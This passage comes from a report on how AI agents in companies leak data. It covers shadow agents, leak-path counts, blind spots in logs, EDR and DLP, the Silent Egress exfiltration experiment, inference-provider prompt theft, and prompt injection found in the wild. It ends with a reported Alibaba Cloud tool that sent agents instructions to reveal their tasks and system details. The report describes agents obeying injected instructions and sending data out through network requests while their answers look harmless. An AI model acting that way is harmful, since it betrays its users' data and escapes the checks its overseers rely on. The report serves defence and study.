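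The gap may also be growing. In Gravitee's surveys, the share of organisations with more than 150 agents rose from 7% to 16% between April and November 2026, while the share of agents that organisations monitored and secured went from 56% to 57%. At those monitoring rates, a company that grew from 100 agents to 200 would go from 44 unmonitored agents to 86.

### Employees deploy agents without a review

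Security teams used to hear about a new business system because someone had to buy it, install it or request database access. Now an employee can build an agent without any of these steps, by describing a task in a product the company already pays for. For example, a sales manager might build an agent inside the customer database to answer routine enquiries. If the agent uses the manager's own credentials, as Markovic reports agents often do, it can immediately open every customer record that the manager can.

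The manager may not think of this as deploying software. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that building a new workflow can feel like making a shortcut. In the Token Security survey, respondents most often found shadow agents in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language model platforms (47%), followed by online business software with built-in automation (40%) and workflows made by developers (40%). Many companies want their staff to experiment in these places, so a list of approved agents will miss a lot of what people build there.

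Most employees who use unapproved tools know that they should ask first. In Okta's survey of knowledge workers, only 6% gave not knowing the rule as a reason. More common reasons were that using their own account was easier (80%), their team already used the tool (78%), the approval process was too slow or difficult (57%), and the approved tools didn't meet their needs (49%). Reminding staff of the policy would do little to address these reasons.

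Other results suggest that security teams do hold agents back. In Okta's *Survey* (2026), 69% of 150 IT and security decision-makers said security concerns were slowing the adoption of agents. But in the survey that Zorz describes, 62% of respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Both can be true of the same company, because a security review can delay some agents while employees build others without going through it, and a slower review gives them more reason to avoid it. The surveys are consistent with this explanation but don't prove that slow approval causes shadow agents.

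Responsibility for securing AI is also often divided. In Pentera's survey, 56% of security chiefs said several teams shared it, and 20% said it belonged to the security team alone. *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read* (RK, 2026) argues that companies tend to send questions about AI security to their data science teams, which can judge a model's behaviour but may have no authority over access rights or logs. The engineers who have spent decades securing connections between systems may hear about an agent only once it is running.

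Restricting a new agent in advance is difficult because nobody yet knows everything it will need, and restricting it later, once people depend on it, may break something useful. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that organisations put off the restrictions until they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes".

### Suppliers add agents to approved products

A company can also acquire agents without any employee deciding to build one. Suppose it approved a project tracker several years ago that only stored tasks and comments. The threat model left out comment text, even when an outside contractor wrote it. Then the supplier adds an agent that reads comments, searches connected files and sends messages. The contractor's comments are now an entry point for prompt injection, although the company still has the same supplier, contract and user accounts.

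Many companies review a product when they buy it or renew the contract. Suppliers can release new features at any time, without a purchase or renewal to prompt a review. Nudge Security found agents on 15 platforms, including those of Atlassian, which makes project-tracking software, and the automation service Zapier. Its technology chief, Jaime Blasco, told Markovic that everyday platforms are turning into agent platforms "whether or not anyone decided they should be".

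Connections between products can create the same problem. When an employee clicks "allow" so that an AI tool can read a mailbox, the two services usually set up an OAuth grant, a permission that lets one service use another without the employee's password. The grant lasts until somebody revokes it, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool. If the supplier later turns the tool from a chatbot into an agent, the agent may already have permission to read the mailbox. Nudge Security found at least one connection to an Anthropic product in 74% of organisations and to an OpenAI product in 67%.

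Companies can often switch new features off, and some suppliers leave them off until an administrator turns them on. These controls help only if the administrator knows what the feature can access and treats allowing it as a change to the threat model. An administrator who manages hundreds of settings may see an agent as just another option.

### Agents change after approval

Even a careful review describes an agent only as it was at the time. In Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*, Omar Khawaja of the data company Databricks says that AI components change constantly, while existing security controls are designed for assets that stay the same. Suppose a company reviewed its email assistant in March and found the risk acceptable. By November, the supplier might have replaced the model, a manager might have rewritten the instructions,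 and an administrator might have added a tool for calendar invitations.

A new model can change how the assistant responds to the same email, and so can new instructions. A supplier may update the model without asking customers for approval. An assistant that used to summarise only the messages an employee selected might start reading the whole inbox every morning, which exposes it to far more text from strangers. Adding the calendar tool creates a new way to send data out.

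The assistant's access can also grow without anyone changing the assistant. If it works with an employee's permissions and the employee joins the finance team, the assistant can open the finance files too. If someone moves salary records into a shared folder, every agent that can search the folder gains access to them. But according to Nudge Security, an agent's access may stay the same after its creator changes roles, leaving it with permissions the employee no longer needs.

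Agents that nobody uses any more can also keep their access. Only 21% of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token Security had a formal process for retiring agents. An abandoned agent that still runs on a schedule may keep reading new email, and the employee who knew its purpose may have left.

When developers change ordinary software after approval, they can compare the old and new code, test it and record who approved the release. These procedures work less well for an agent whose behaviour depends on a supplier's model, a paragraph of instructions and the contents of shared folders. A company could repeat its review whenever one of these changes, but it would first have to detect the change.

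### Reviews examine components, but the risk is in the combination

A reviewer with up-to-date information can still miss a leak path by checking one component at a time. A connector to the customer database looks safe if only authorised employees can use it, and a web browsing tool looks safe if it can't open internal files. But an agent that has both can send customer records to a stranger's website.

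Because a leak needs private data, untrusted content and a way out, the number of possible paths can be calculated. If an agent has p private sources, u untrusted inputs and c outward channels, it has

p × u × c

possible paths, each with one item of each kind.

Suppose the company has extended its email assistant. The assistant can read five private sources: the mailbox, shared files, customer database, calendar and staff chat. It takes in four kinds of untrusted text: incoming email, web pages, documents with outside authors and descriptions of third-party tools. It can send data out by loading a web address, sending an email or inviting an outside guest to a calendar entry. That gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible paths. On one of them, instructions on a web page make the assistant copy customer records into a calendar invitation.

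A reviewer who checks the components separately has 12 items to check. If the company adds a tool that posts messages to a supplier's website, the reviewer has one more item, but the assistant has 20 more paths, because the new channel can carry data from any of the five private sources in response to instructions in any of the four untrusted inputs.

| Change to the assistant | Calculation | Possible paths |
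|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 4 × 3 | 60 |
| One more private source | 6 × 4 × 3 | 72 |
| One more untrusted input | 5 × 5 × 3 | 75 |
| One more outward channel | 5 × 4 × 4 | 80 |
| One more of each | 6 × 5 × 4 | 120 |
| No outward channels | 5 × 4 × 0 | 0 |

The 60 paths are not equally dangerous. Some may not work because of how the company has set up the tools, and others may expose little of value. Removing one outward channel closes 20 paths at once, so the company doesn't need 60 separate defences. The count matters for reviews because it shows how a small addition can change the risk of everything already in place. The person who approves the new channel may know the supplier's website well without knowing anything about the customer database.

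Connections between agents make component reviews even less reliable. Suppose the company splits the assistant's work between two agents. A research agent reads the four kinds of untrusted text but has no private data, so it has no leak paths. A second agent has the five private sources and the three outward channels but reads only what employees write, so it has none either. Both agents would pass separate reviews. But if the research agent starts sending its summaries to the second agent, an outsider's instructions may travel inside a summary, and the pair has up to 60 leak paths.

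Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Are Here. Security Must Be an Accelerator for AI Transformation* describes a similar danger, in which a research agent reads a malicious web page and passes its instructions to a trusted financial agent. In another of its examples, a company gives a general scripting tool to an agent that summarises job applications, without realising that the tool also lets the agent send data out. RK adds that systems often pass text from one component to another without checking it again. In Gravitee's newer survey, 97% of respondents had agents that could communicate with other agents, and 40% had connections to agents in other organisations, whose side of the exchange the respondents' own reviewers may not be able to see.

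### Are agents a new risk or an inherited one?

Some security specialists think talk of agents as a new threat distracts companies from faults they have had for years. *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it* (Cosgrove, 2026) takes this position, and Centric Consulting's *AI agents aren't creating security problems, they're revealing them* gives the argument in more detail. In many organisations, administrators copy permissions from one employee to the next, people keep their old access when they change jobs, and temporarily shared files stay shared. Staff rarely notice the extra access because finding the files takes effort. An agent removes that effort and can bring up a forgotten document in answer to an ordinary question.

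On this view, companies already know what to do. They should give each account only the access it needs, review permissions, keep an inventory and revoke unused credentials. Pentera similarly says that AI amplifies old failures, such as incomplete inventories and unclear accountability, rather than creating an entirely new category of risk. Microsoft recommends applying long-standing security principles to agents and says the change is that these principles now apply to non-human users working at speed and scale. All of these companies sell security products or advice, so the inherited-risk view has commercial backers, as do the alarming surveys.

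The argument is right about much of the problem. If a permission error lets every employee open a salary spreadsheet, a dishonest employee could copy it without an agent, and correcting the permission protects it from both. Shadow agents resemble the unapproved apps and personal phones that security teams have dealt with for years. Old-fashioned credential theft also works against AI products. Markovic recounts that in 2025 attackers stole the OAuth tokens that customers had granted to Drift, an AI chat tool, and used them to take data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce systems. The attackers didn't have to trick a model, and revoking unused grants would have reduced the damage.

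The surveys also suggest that many companies haven't properly tried the existing remedies. In Okta's June survey, 21% of organisations used shared credentials or accounts with broad permissions for their agents, a practice that security teams have long considered unsafe for ordinary software. Most respondents in the survey that Zorz covers agreed that limiting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat. But when they had to name their two main controls, only about a quarter picked explicitly defining what an agent may do, which made it the least popular option.

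The argument fails when the permissions are already correct. The employee in the email example needs access to both the price list and messages from outside. A perfect permissions review would leave both in place, and the assistant could still leak the list if it followed a stranger's instructions. EchoLeak worked this way. Existing access controls check whether an account may open a file, and they rely on the assumption that whoever controls the account has chosen to open it. With a person, that assumption usually fails only after someone steals a password or the employee turns dishonest, but an email may be enough to make it fail with an agent.

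Defenders of the inherited-risk view can answer that treating outside text as untrusted is also an old principle, and that least privilege should apply to each task an agent performs as well as to the employee it works for. That is a good answer, but it changes their claim. Most companies assign permissions to people and review them from time to time. To apply the same principles to an agent, a company would have to decide, for each task, which files the agent may open after reading a stranger's email and where it may send anything afterwards. An ordinary permissions review doesn't cover those decisions.

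The usual clean-up of unneeded access would remove only some of the possible paths. If a review found that the extended email assistant needed only three of its five private sources, removing the other two would reduce the number of paths from 60 to 36. The company would have less data at risk without buying a new product, but the remaining 36 paths would run through data that the assistant needs for its work.

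## What do existing security tools miss when an agent leaks data?

A leak along any of those 36 paths would pass through systems the company already monitors, and several of those systems would record part of it. In the price-list leak, a competitor's email made the assistant send the prices out in a web address while answering the employee's question. Each record would look like normal work, because the alerts built on these records depend on assumptions about people and ordinary programs that don't hold for agents.

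### Access management and audit logs

The access management system would record that the employee signed in that morning from the usual laptop. The assistant might not sign in, because it can use a permission the employee granted weeks earlier. The file server's audit log would record that the employee's account opened the price list, and when. Some products also record which application opened the file. Without that detail, an analyst can't tell whether the employee or the assistant opened it.

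Alerts on these records are triggered by signs that someone else has taken over the account, such as a run of failed passwords, or that its owner has started to behave strangely. Like the access controls, they are designed on the assumption that the account's owner chose to open the file. In the leak, the account, laptop and permission are all correct, and the outsider who chose the file never touches them. No entry links the price list to the competitor's email, because the two appear together only in the model's context window.

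Access speed is also a poor sign of a leak. An employee who opens forty files in a minute stands out, but an AI assistant may do that to answer one question about a contract. If the security team keeps its old threshold, it will get an alert for every run that opens many files, but if it raises the threshold, it will be less likely to notice a person copying files under the same account.

These tools would still catch an outsider who signs in with a stolen password from an unfamiliar place. If injected instructions made the assistant request files that the employee can't open, the log would contain a series of refusals. New permissions also leave a record, so the team can find an agent when an employee connects it to a mailbox. After a leak, an investigator can use the audit log to see which files the account opened and when, provided the supplier's software wrote the entries.

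### The gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarise a file for an employee without the audit log showing that it had opened the file. He reported the flaw to Microsoft, which rated it "important", one step below its highest rating, and fixed it on its own servers on 17 August.

Microsoft told Korman that it would not list the flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities and had no plans to notify customers. It reserved such listings for critical flaws in its cloud services, and customers had nothing to install. Two days after the repair, Korman published *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*. He argued that companies needed to know their logs might be wrong because they rely on them in investigations and legal disputes.

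Microsoft's reasoning applies to flaws that stop mattering once the supplier repairs them, but it applies less well to a log, because the repair can't restore the missing entries. Korman also pointed out that the gap could occur by accident in ordinary use. For a company that used Copilot before the repair, the lack of a log entry therefore isn't evidence that Copilot didn't access a file. According to Korman, Michael Bargury of Zenity had already described the problem in 2024, so the gap may have lasted for a year or more.

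This single fault in one product doesn't show that suppliers' logs are generally unreliable. But nobody could have found it by reading the log, since an incomplete log looks just like a complete one. A company can test for such gaps by having an agent open a harmless file and checking whether the log records it.

### Endpoint detection

If the email assistant runs on its supplier's servers, the file search and the web request would happen on machines where the company can't install its own software. On the employee's laptop, EDR would record a browser that the employee opened hours earlier. If the assistant is a desktop application, EDR would record that a known program started, and perhaps that it connected to the internet.

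EDR tools alert on malicious programs and on trusted programs that behave unusually, such as a word processor that opens a command window. They are built on the assumption that an attack will involve one or the other. The competitor's attack is a paragraph of English. An agent the company approved acts on it by searching files and loading pages, which is what the company bought it to do.

Coding agents can trigger false alerts because they open command windows, download packages and edit settings all day, and EDR rules look for the same actions in an intruder. A team that gets hundreds of these alerts will be tempted to exempt the agents, but the exemption will also cover an attacker who hijacks one.

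If injected instructions made a coding agent run known malware, EDR would still catch the malware, and it has a good chance of noticing an agent that reads the laptop's saved passwords. The record of programs that start on each laptop can also reveal shadow agents that employees installed themselves.

### Data loss prevention

If the assistant's web request does pass through the company's DLP software, the software would compare the contents of the web address with its rules and record any match. A rule for the price list might look for the document's confidentiality label, its product codes or a long passage copied from it. Each of these checks depends on the data still resembling the original when it leaves, which is a reasonable assumption for a departing employee who attaches the file to an email.

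A language model can read several pages of figures and write that the largest customers pay 18% below the list price. That sentence contains much of what a competitor would want to know, but it has no label, product code or copied passage for a simple rule to match. A rule that uses machine learning might classify it as commercial information, but would probably also flag many of the ordinary messages that a sales team sends to its customers.

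Data loss prevention software can catch a leak only on a channel it inspects. A company that set it up only for staff email and uploads from laptops gets no record when an assistant running on its supplier's servers loads a web page. Even on a channel it monitors, software that inspects each request separately can miss a leak that is visible only across several requests.

Some valuable data is hard to reword, though. A thief can't use a card number or password unless every character is right, so an agent that leaks one will often copy it exactly. DLP rules are good at recognising such formats. DLP software would also catch an agent that attaches an unaltered labelled file to an email.

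### Network logs

The company's firewall or proxy can record the request to the competitor's site only if the request leaves from the company's network. If the assistant runs on the supplier's servers, the request would leave from the supplier's data centre, and the company's log would contain an encrypted connection between the employee's browser and an approved service, as it does for every other run.

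Encryption limits what the log records even when the agent runs inside the company. The log would include the name of the competitor's site, but the prices are in the part of the address after the name. An analyst can read that part only if the company decrypts its web traffic at the proxy, and many companies don't do this for all sites.

Network security tools mostly look for large transfers and for connections to sites that are known to be malicious or that nobody in the company has contacted before. An assistant that follows links in suppliers' emails visits unfamiliar sites every day, so a leak to a new site may not stand out. The leak can also be too small to flag, since a few hundred prices take up less space than a photograph. In EchoLeak, the employee's browser sent the data to a Microsoft Teams domain, which few companies would treat as suspicious.

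The log is far more useful for an agent with a narrow job. An agent that only files invoices may need to contact just two or three services, so a request to any other site is a strong warning sign. Network tools would also block a leak to a site already on a list of malicious sites, whatever the request contained.

Gathering all these records in a SIEM helps less here than it did with the departing employee. A rule that flags access to a sensitive file followed within a minute by a request to a new site would raise an alert for the leak, but also for the ordinary run in which the email assistant reads a contract and then loads a carrier's tracking page. To tell the two apart, an analyst would need to know what the assistant had read before it chose each step, and none of these tools records that.

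### Checks on the final answer

Some companies add a check made for AI systems, in which a filter or a second model examines the agent's answer before the employee reads it. In the price-list leak, the answer would pass this check because it was an accurate summary of deliveries. Checking only the answer makes sense for a chatbot, which produces nothing but text, but an agent has already run its tool calls by the time it writes an answer, and the answer need not mention them.

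The check can still stop a leak that, like EchoLeak, depends on the answer itself. It might also catch an answer that includes prices the employee never asked for.

### The Silent Egress experiment

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, February 2026), a paper by a team at eBay, measured how much a check on the final answer would miss. It studied agents that automatically load a web page and add its title, description and text to the context window. The user asks for a summary and may never see the part of the page that contains the injected instructions.

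The researchers built the whole system on their own machines, with invented secrets. In every run, they asked a program based on a small open model, qwen2.5:7b, to summarise a page. One server supplied pages with injected instructions and another recorded any request that reached the attacker's address. The secret was already in the context window, so the model didn't have to search for it.

Lan and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, one simpler and one more complicated, in four parts of the page. The agent reached the page either directly or through a redirect, which sends a visitor from one address to another. The team ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

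The agent sent a request to the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88.1%. The abstract gives the rate as about 89%, which matches the rate in the runs with redirects. With the simpler instructions, the attack worked in 238 of 240 runs, and the instructions' position on the page made little difference.

In 95% of the successful attacks (about 402 of 423), the data left only through network requests and the answer to the user looked harmless. A perfect check on the final answer would therefore have caught only about 21 leaks.

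Lan and colleagues also ran the agent 120 times on pages without injected instructions, and it never contacted the attacker's server. This confirms that the instructions caused the leaks. They also treat the result as a false positive rate of zero for network monitoring, which is too generous because an ordinary page gives the agent no reason to contact that particular server, and the researchers knew its address in advance. A security team would have to pick out the hostile address from all the sites its agents load for legitimate reasons.

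### Defences in the prompt and on the network

The researchers then tested defences against the simplest attack, which puts the instructions in the body of a page that the agent loads directly. Two of the defences add text to the model's input. One adds a standing instruction never to obey web content, and the other adds labels around outside text to mark it as untrusted. The network defences use ordinary code to check the agent's request before it goes out. An allowlist, for example, blocks requests to all unapproved sites.

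| Defence | Runs with an attempt to send the secret (of 30) | Runs in which it got out (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Standing instruction | 20 | 20 |
| Labels around outside text | 30 | 30 |
| Standing instruction and labels | 17 | 17 |
| Allowlist | 30 | 0 |
| Rules against suspicious addresses | 25 | 0 |
| Filter for telltale words | 7 | 0 |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0 | 0 |
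| All of these together | 0 | 0 |

The standing instruction helped, but the secret still leaked in 20 of 30 runs. When the labels were added to the instruction, it leaked in 17 of 30, a difference that could easily be chance with so few runs. The labels alone changed nothing.

The allowlist row shows most clearly why the location of a defence matters. The model followed the injected instructions in all 30 runs, but no data got out because the code that blocked the requests didn't depend on the model's judgement. The blocked requests would also have given a security team 30 alerts about an attack that no check on the model's answer would have found.

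The perfect score is weak evidence that an allowlist works well in practice, because the researchers deliberately chose an attacker's address that no reasonable list would include. They acknowledge that an attacker could send data through a trusted site, as happened in EchoLeak. They also didn't measure how much the allowlist restricts the agent's legitimate work. Their list had four entries, and an agent limited to those sites couldn't summarise most web pages.

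The success of the rules against suspicious addresses is weaker evidence, because those rules matched certain words and the attack requests printed in the paper contain one of them. A real attacker's requests would be unlikely to contain those words.

The two content filters stand in for DLP, but their results are too puzzling to support any conclusion about it. A filter that checks outgoing requests shouldn't affect how often the model tries to send one, yet attempts fell from 30 to 7 with one filter and to none with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes rewrote the secret and that it avoided random-looking text while the filter was on. But rewritten secrets should have got past the word filter and appeared as leaks, and the set-up, as described, gave the model no information about a filter. The second filter, as the paper defines it, would also have let through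 the paper's example key.

### How far a small test model limits the result

The 7b in the model's name means it has 7 billion parameters, the numbers that developers adjust during training. A model of that size can run on a good laptop. Alibaba released this one in 2024, and the 88% success rate doesn't apply to the much newer models that companies use for demanding work in late 2026. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, resisted known attacks far better.

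Lan and colleagues tested only one model, so their data can't show whether larger models are more or less vulnerable. They expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, since a model that follows instructions better should also follow injected ones better. That may be true of models that haven't been trained to resist prompt injection. But developers now train for this resistance, and test results for recent models show that skill with tools and resistance to injected instructions can improve together.

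The paper also describes its success rates as a lower bound, because the tests used plain instructions and a skilled attacker would use better ones. But the tests also made the attack easier by placing the secret directly in the context window and giving the model almost no standing instructions. These choices push the rate in opposite directions, so the rate for other agents could be above or below 88%. The result is still relevant to companies that run small models on their own hardware to save money or keep data in-house.

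The 95% figure depends less on model size because it describes where evidence of a leak appears once an attack has succeeded, and any agent that can load a web address can do so without mentioning it. A stronger model may well be better at completing the user's task along with the attacker's, which would make its answer look more convincing. The share would differ for other models, but a company can't expect leaks to be visible in a more capable model's answers.

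### Leaks at outside model providers

The contents of an agent's context window can also leak when the agent has done nothing wrong. Many agents use a model on another company's servers, which receive the accumulated text at every step. In a run with five tool calls, the model's host receives six requests, and five of them include an email retrieved by the first call. A thief who copied only the last request would have almost everything the agent had read.

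Inference providers are firms that run models for others. Some customers reach them through a service such as OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of many providers. The customer's network log records the connection to OpenRouter, an approved service, but not which provider received the request.

The security company Dragos tested what happens to prompts after they reach AI providers, and its chief research officer, HD Moore, published the results on 19 November 2026. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the team put canaries into about two million prompts and found breaches at three providers. Each canary was a planted secret used in only one place, so any later use of it meant that somebody had read that prompt. The canaries included unique web links and, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026),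 working keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service, AWS.

The thieves didn't use prompt injection or otherwise trick a model or an agent, so an agent that resisted every injected instruction would have lost the same data.

*OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that none of the three providers knew of the theft until Dragos told them. The study ran from July to November, and the earliest breach dated from mid-July. In the largest breach, an attacker stole every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. Some of the keys were in requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, which suggests that the attacker was copying traffic as it arrived. The attacker tried some of the keys within hours, then searched the accounts for more credentials.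 Dragos considers it almost certain that the thieves also copied real customers' requests, because the same systems processed both.

*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that two of the three breaches included requests with Zero Data Retention, a setting under which a provider promises not to routinely store prompts and responses after processing them. The promise covers only storage, so it does not protect against an intruder who copies the text as it arrives.

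Other leaks didn't involve a break-in. On a marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest seller, some sellers switched on logging and collected the prompts. According to The Hacker News, one seller manually tried passwords found in two prompts. A separate routing service had been sending some traffic there without telling customers, so a company could have used a seller it had never heard of. Another seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, so the model worked from text that neither the customer nor the agent's developer had written.

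Dragos also found that a Chinese AI company's systems had loaded the links from more than half of the test prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Dragos identified the company as MiniMax. On 24 November, MiniMax said that a security monitoring system had extracted links from some requests, logged them and automatically opened some. It said it had switched the system off on the routes it had confirmed and had found no sign, apart from the opened links, that prompts had reached third parties.

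A loaded link is weaker evidence of theft than an attempt to use a stolen key, because security software often opens links to check them. The Hacker News reports a case that is harder to explain as an automated check. Someone posted a secret link from a Dragos prompt in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos concluded that the person who posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. If the prompt went to MiniMax, however, the link could also have come from that company's log of links. The chat message therefore suggests that people, and not only software, had access to the link, but it doesn't prove that anyone kept the rest of the prompt.

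OpenRouter responded on 22 November. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), the company says it removed three providers, notified all potentially affected customers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for a particular model). Some of these withdrawals were precautionary, so not all 125 endpoints had confirmed failures. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company is now adapting Dragos's method for its own regular tests and checking whether providers forward requests to others. It had not named the three removed providers by 1 December.

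Dragos's count of breaches is a minimum, because it misses thieves who read a prompt but don't try to use the canary keys and links in it. The study also doesn't give the share of providers with a breach, because Dragos didn't publish results for a representative sample.

The customer's own tools could still help in some of these cases. DLP software that inspects traffic to the provider could block a password before it leaves, and if a thief uses a stolen key, the system it opens will log a sign-in from an unfamiliar server. Using a leaked price list would leave no such record, because a competitor who obtained it from a provider could read it without contacting any of the company's systems.

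## Are attackers already using prompt injection to steal data?

Attackers are trying to steal data with prompt injection, but there is much less evidence that they have succeeded. Some public web pages contain hidden instructions that ask AI agents for passwords or keys, and criminals sell tools for writing such instructions. In the only well-documented theft where prompt injection was the likely method, the thief took a software company's publishing credential. No equally well-documented public case shows an outsider using prompt injection to take a company's mail, files or customer records. But the theft of something like a price list leaves few traces, so there may be far more thefts than known cases.

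### Four kinds of evidence

News reports often describe four kinds of finding as attacks. One is the laboratory demonstration, in which researchers build an agent, attack it and measure the result. Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, put ordinary emails and emails with hidden instructions through a summariser at the security company Forcepoint. Gibney set the criteria for success in advance, and the hidden text worked every time. The summariser had no safeguards, so the test is weak evidence of how often a protected product would fail, or whether anyone has attacked one.

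Flaws such as EchoLeak, in products that companies already use, are more worrying, and researchers find many of them. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. However, customers may never have lost any data to a flaw that researchers reported and a supplier repaired.

Malicious text found in the wild shows that someone outside a laboratory has written an attack, but an agent may not have read the text, obeyed it or had any data to send. To confirm a theft, an investigator needs evidence of the injected text, of an agent acting on it, and of data reaching the attacker.

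Incident databases can blur the line between attacks and security research, so anyone who counts every entry as an attack may count researchers' work as crime. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents. One entry, OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026), covers flaws that the firm Capsule Security found in two products for building agents, and that the suppliers patched. Another, OECD's *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft* (2026), refers to "direct harm", although it covers a flaw that researchers at Zenity Labs found.

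### Google's scan of the public web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for injected instructions on public web pages. Its researchers used Common Crawl, an archive of the English-language web whose monthly snapshots each contain two to three billion pages. Most of the pages are from static sites, including blogs and forums.

The researchers first searched for phrases common in prompt injections. Most early matches were harmless because research papers and security blogs quote the same phrases to explain the attack. The researchers therefore used Google's Gemini model to assess the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people checked the results.

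Many of the remaining passages were pranks. One site hid text instructing AI assistants to tweet like a bird, according to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*. Some site owners wanted summaries of their pages to include useful context, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business over its competitors. Still others tried to keep AI agents away, one by luring them to a page that never finishes loading.

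Google classed two kinds of instruction as malicious. A number of sites tried to make an assistant delete the files on its user's computer, and fewer tried to steal data. SecurityWeek reports that some of the sites trying to steal data instructed assistants to collect credentials and internet addresses and email them to the attacker. Google found the attempts to steal data especially crude, and the example it published came from a site owner running an experiment. Few pages used the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

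Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that pace, the number would triple in a year. But Google didn't publish the counts, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Google thought most of the destructive instructions came from individuals who were experimenting or joking, so part of the rise may be unrelated to crime.

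The scan had large blind spots. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that block automated visitors, which excludes most social media. Searching for known phrases would also miss attacks worded unusually. A web archive also contains no private email, shared documents or calendar invitations, which is the most important gap for a company with an email assistant. A competitor who wants one company's price list has little reason to post instructions on a public page and wait for the right agent to visit. The scan is therefore better evidence about indiscriminate attacks than about targeted ones.

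Google's researchers found prompt injection text on web pages but did not observe any company's agent obeying it. Other outlets made the findings sound more dramatic. AI News (2026), for example, reported that web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents" and attributed the warning to the researchers.

### What Forcepoint and Unit 42 found

Two security companies looked for the same kind of text and drew more alarming conclusions. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live pages that Forcepoint found by searching for similar phrases. One contained instructions to make a $5,000 payment through PayPal, and another contained a command to delete what looked like backups. Other pages contained sillier instructions, such as telling an assistant to write a poem about corn.

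Only one of the ten contained a request for an API key, a credential that lets one program use another. The same passage mentions a "flag", the usual name for the hidden text players look for in hacking competitions, so the page may be part of a game.

Sewani argues that similar text on several sites suggests organised tools. That may be right, but people also copy jokes and examples from each other, and ten pages are too few to tell which explanation is right. Sewani also writes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but names no agent that carried out any of the instructions.

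Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, published 12 cases of prompt injection in March 2026. In the clearest example of criminal intent, a scam page advertising "military" glasses contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on an AI reviewer in actual use.

In Unit 42's wider data, the most common aim was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). The published chart had no separate category for stealing information. The only example of attempted information theft among the 12 cases was a visible notice at the foot of a personal website, apparently meant to extract a company's contact details.

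Unit 42 rated that notice "critical", its highest severity level. Because Unit 42 had "limited defensive visibility" into which techniques succeed, its ratings describe the damage a successful attack could do rather than harm known to have occurred.

The Forcepoint and Unit 42 reports both include the page with the $5,000 payment, so adding their cases together would count it twice. Both companies also sell products that block such pages, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. Still, Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

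*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a later find that fits the same pattern. The security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Payments may suit a public page better than data theft because the attacker earns money at once and doesn't need to know which files a visiting agent can open.

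### Tools for sale

Email and calendar attacks are harder to count, but criminals are preparing for them. In late July 2026, the email security company Proofpoint published *Notes from Underground*, a study of closed criminal forums. It described tools that produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing instructions for AI agents. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month.

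One test file looked like an ordinary confidentiality agreement but contained an instruction to send every spreadsheet to an outside address. Proofpoint wasn't sure that an agent would process text in that part of the file. The calendar invitations are more practical for an attacker, since some calendars add an invitation before the recipient accepts it. An assistant that summarizes the employee's day could then read the instructions in the invitation without the employee doing anything.

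Proofpoint called the methods experimental and said that most reporting on prompt injection still came from research and speculation. Underhill (2026) also notes in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that Proofpoint had not established that exploitation was widespread. An advertisement shows that a seller expects customers, but not how many there are or whether the product works.

Proofpoint also suggests that criminals have been slow to change because they make money by deceiving people, and that still works very well. A fake login page may get an attacker into a mailbox whether or not its owner has an AI assistant. Criminals' incentives could change as more companies use agents, or as people get harder to fool.

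### The Alibaba Cloud case

Injected text can also come from a company the user trusts. In early December 2026, a developer on the Chinese forum V2EX reported strange errors when an AI agent ran Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool for managing cloud services. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the tool worked normally for about an hour, then began to return 7,153 bytes of English text with instructions for the agent in response to some ordinary queries.

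The text presented itself as part of a security check and requested a range of details about the computer and the agent:

- the login name, and the email address the developer used for recording code changes
- the public internet address, and details of any cloud server involved
- the agent's name and model
- the address of the project's code repository
- the agent's task, instructions, limits and permitted tools

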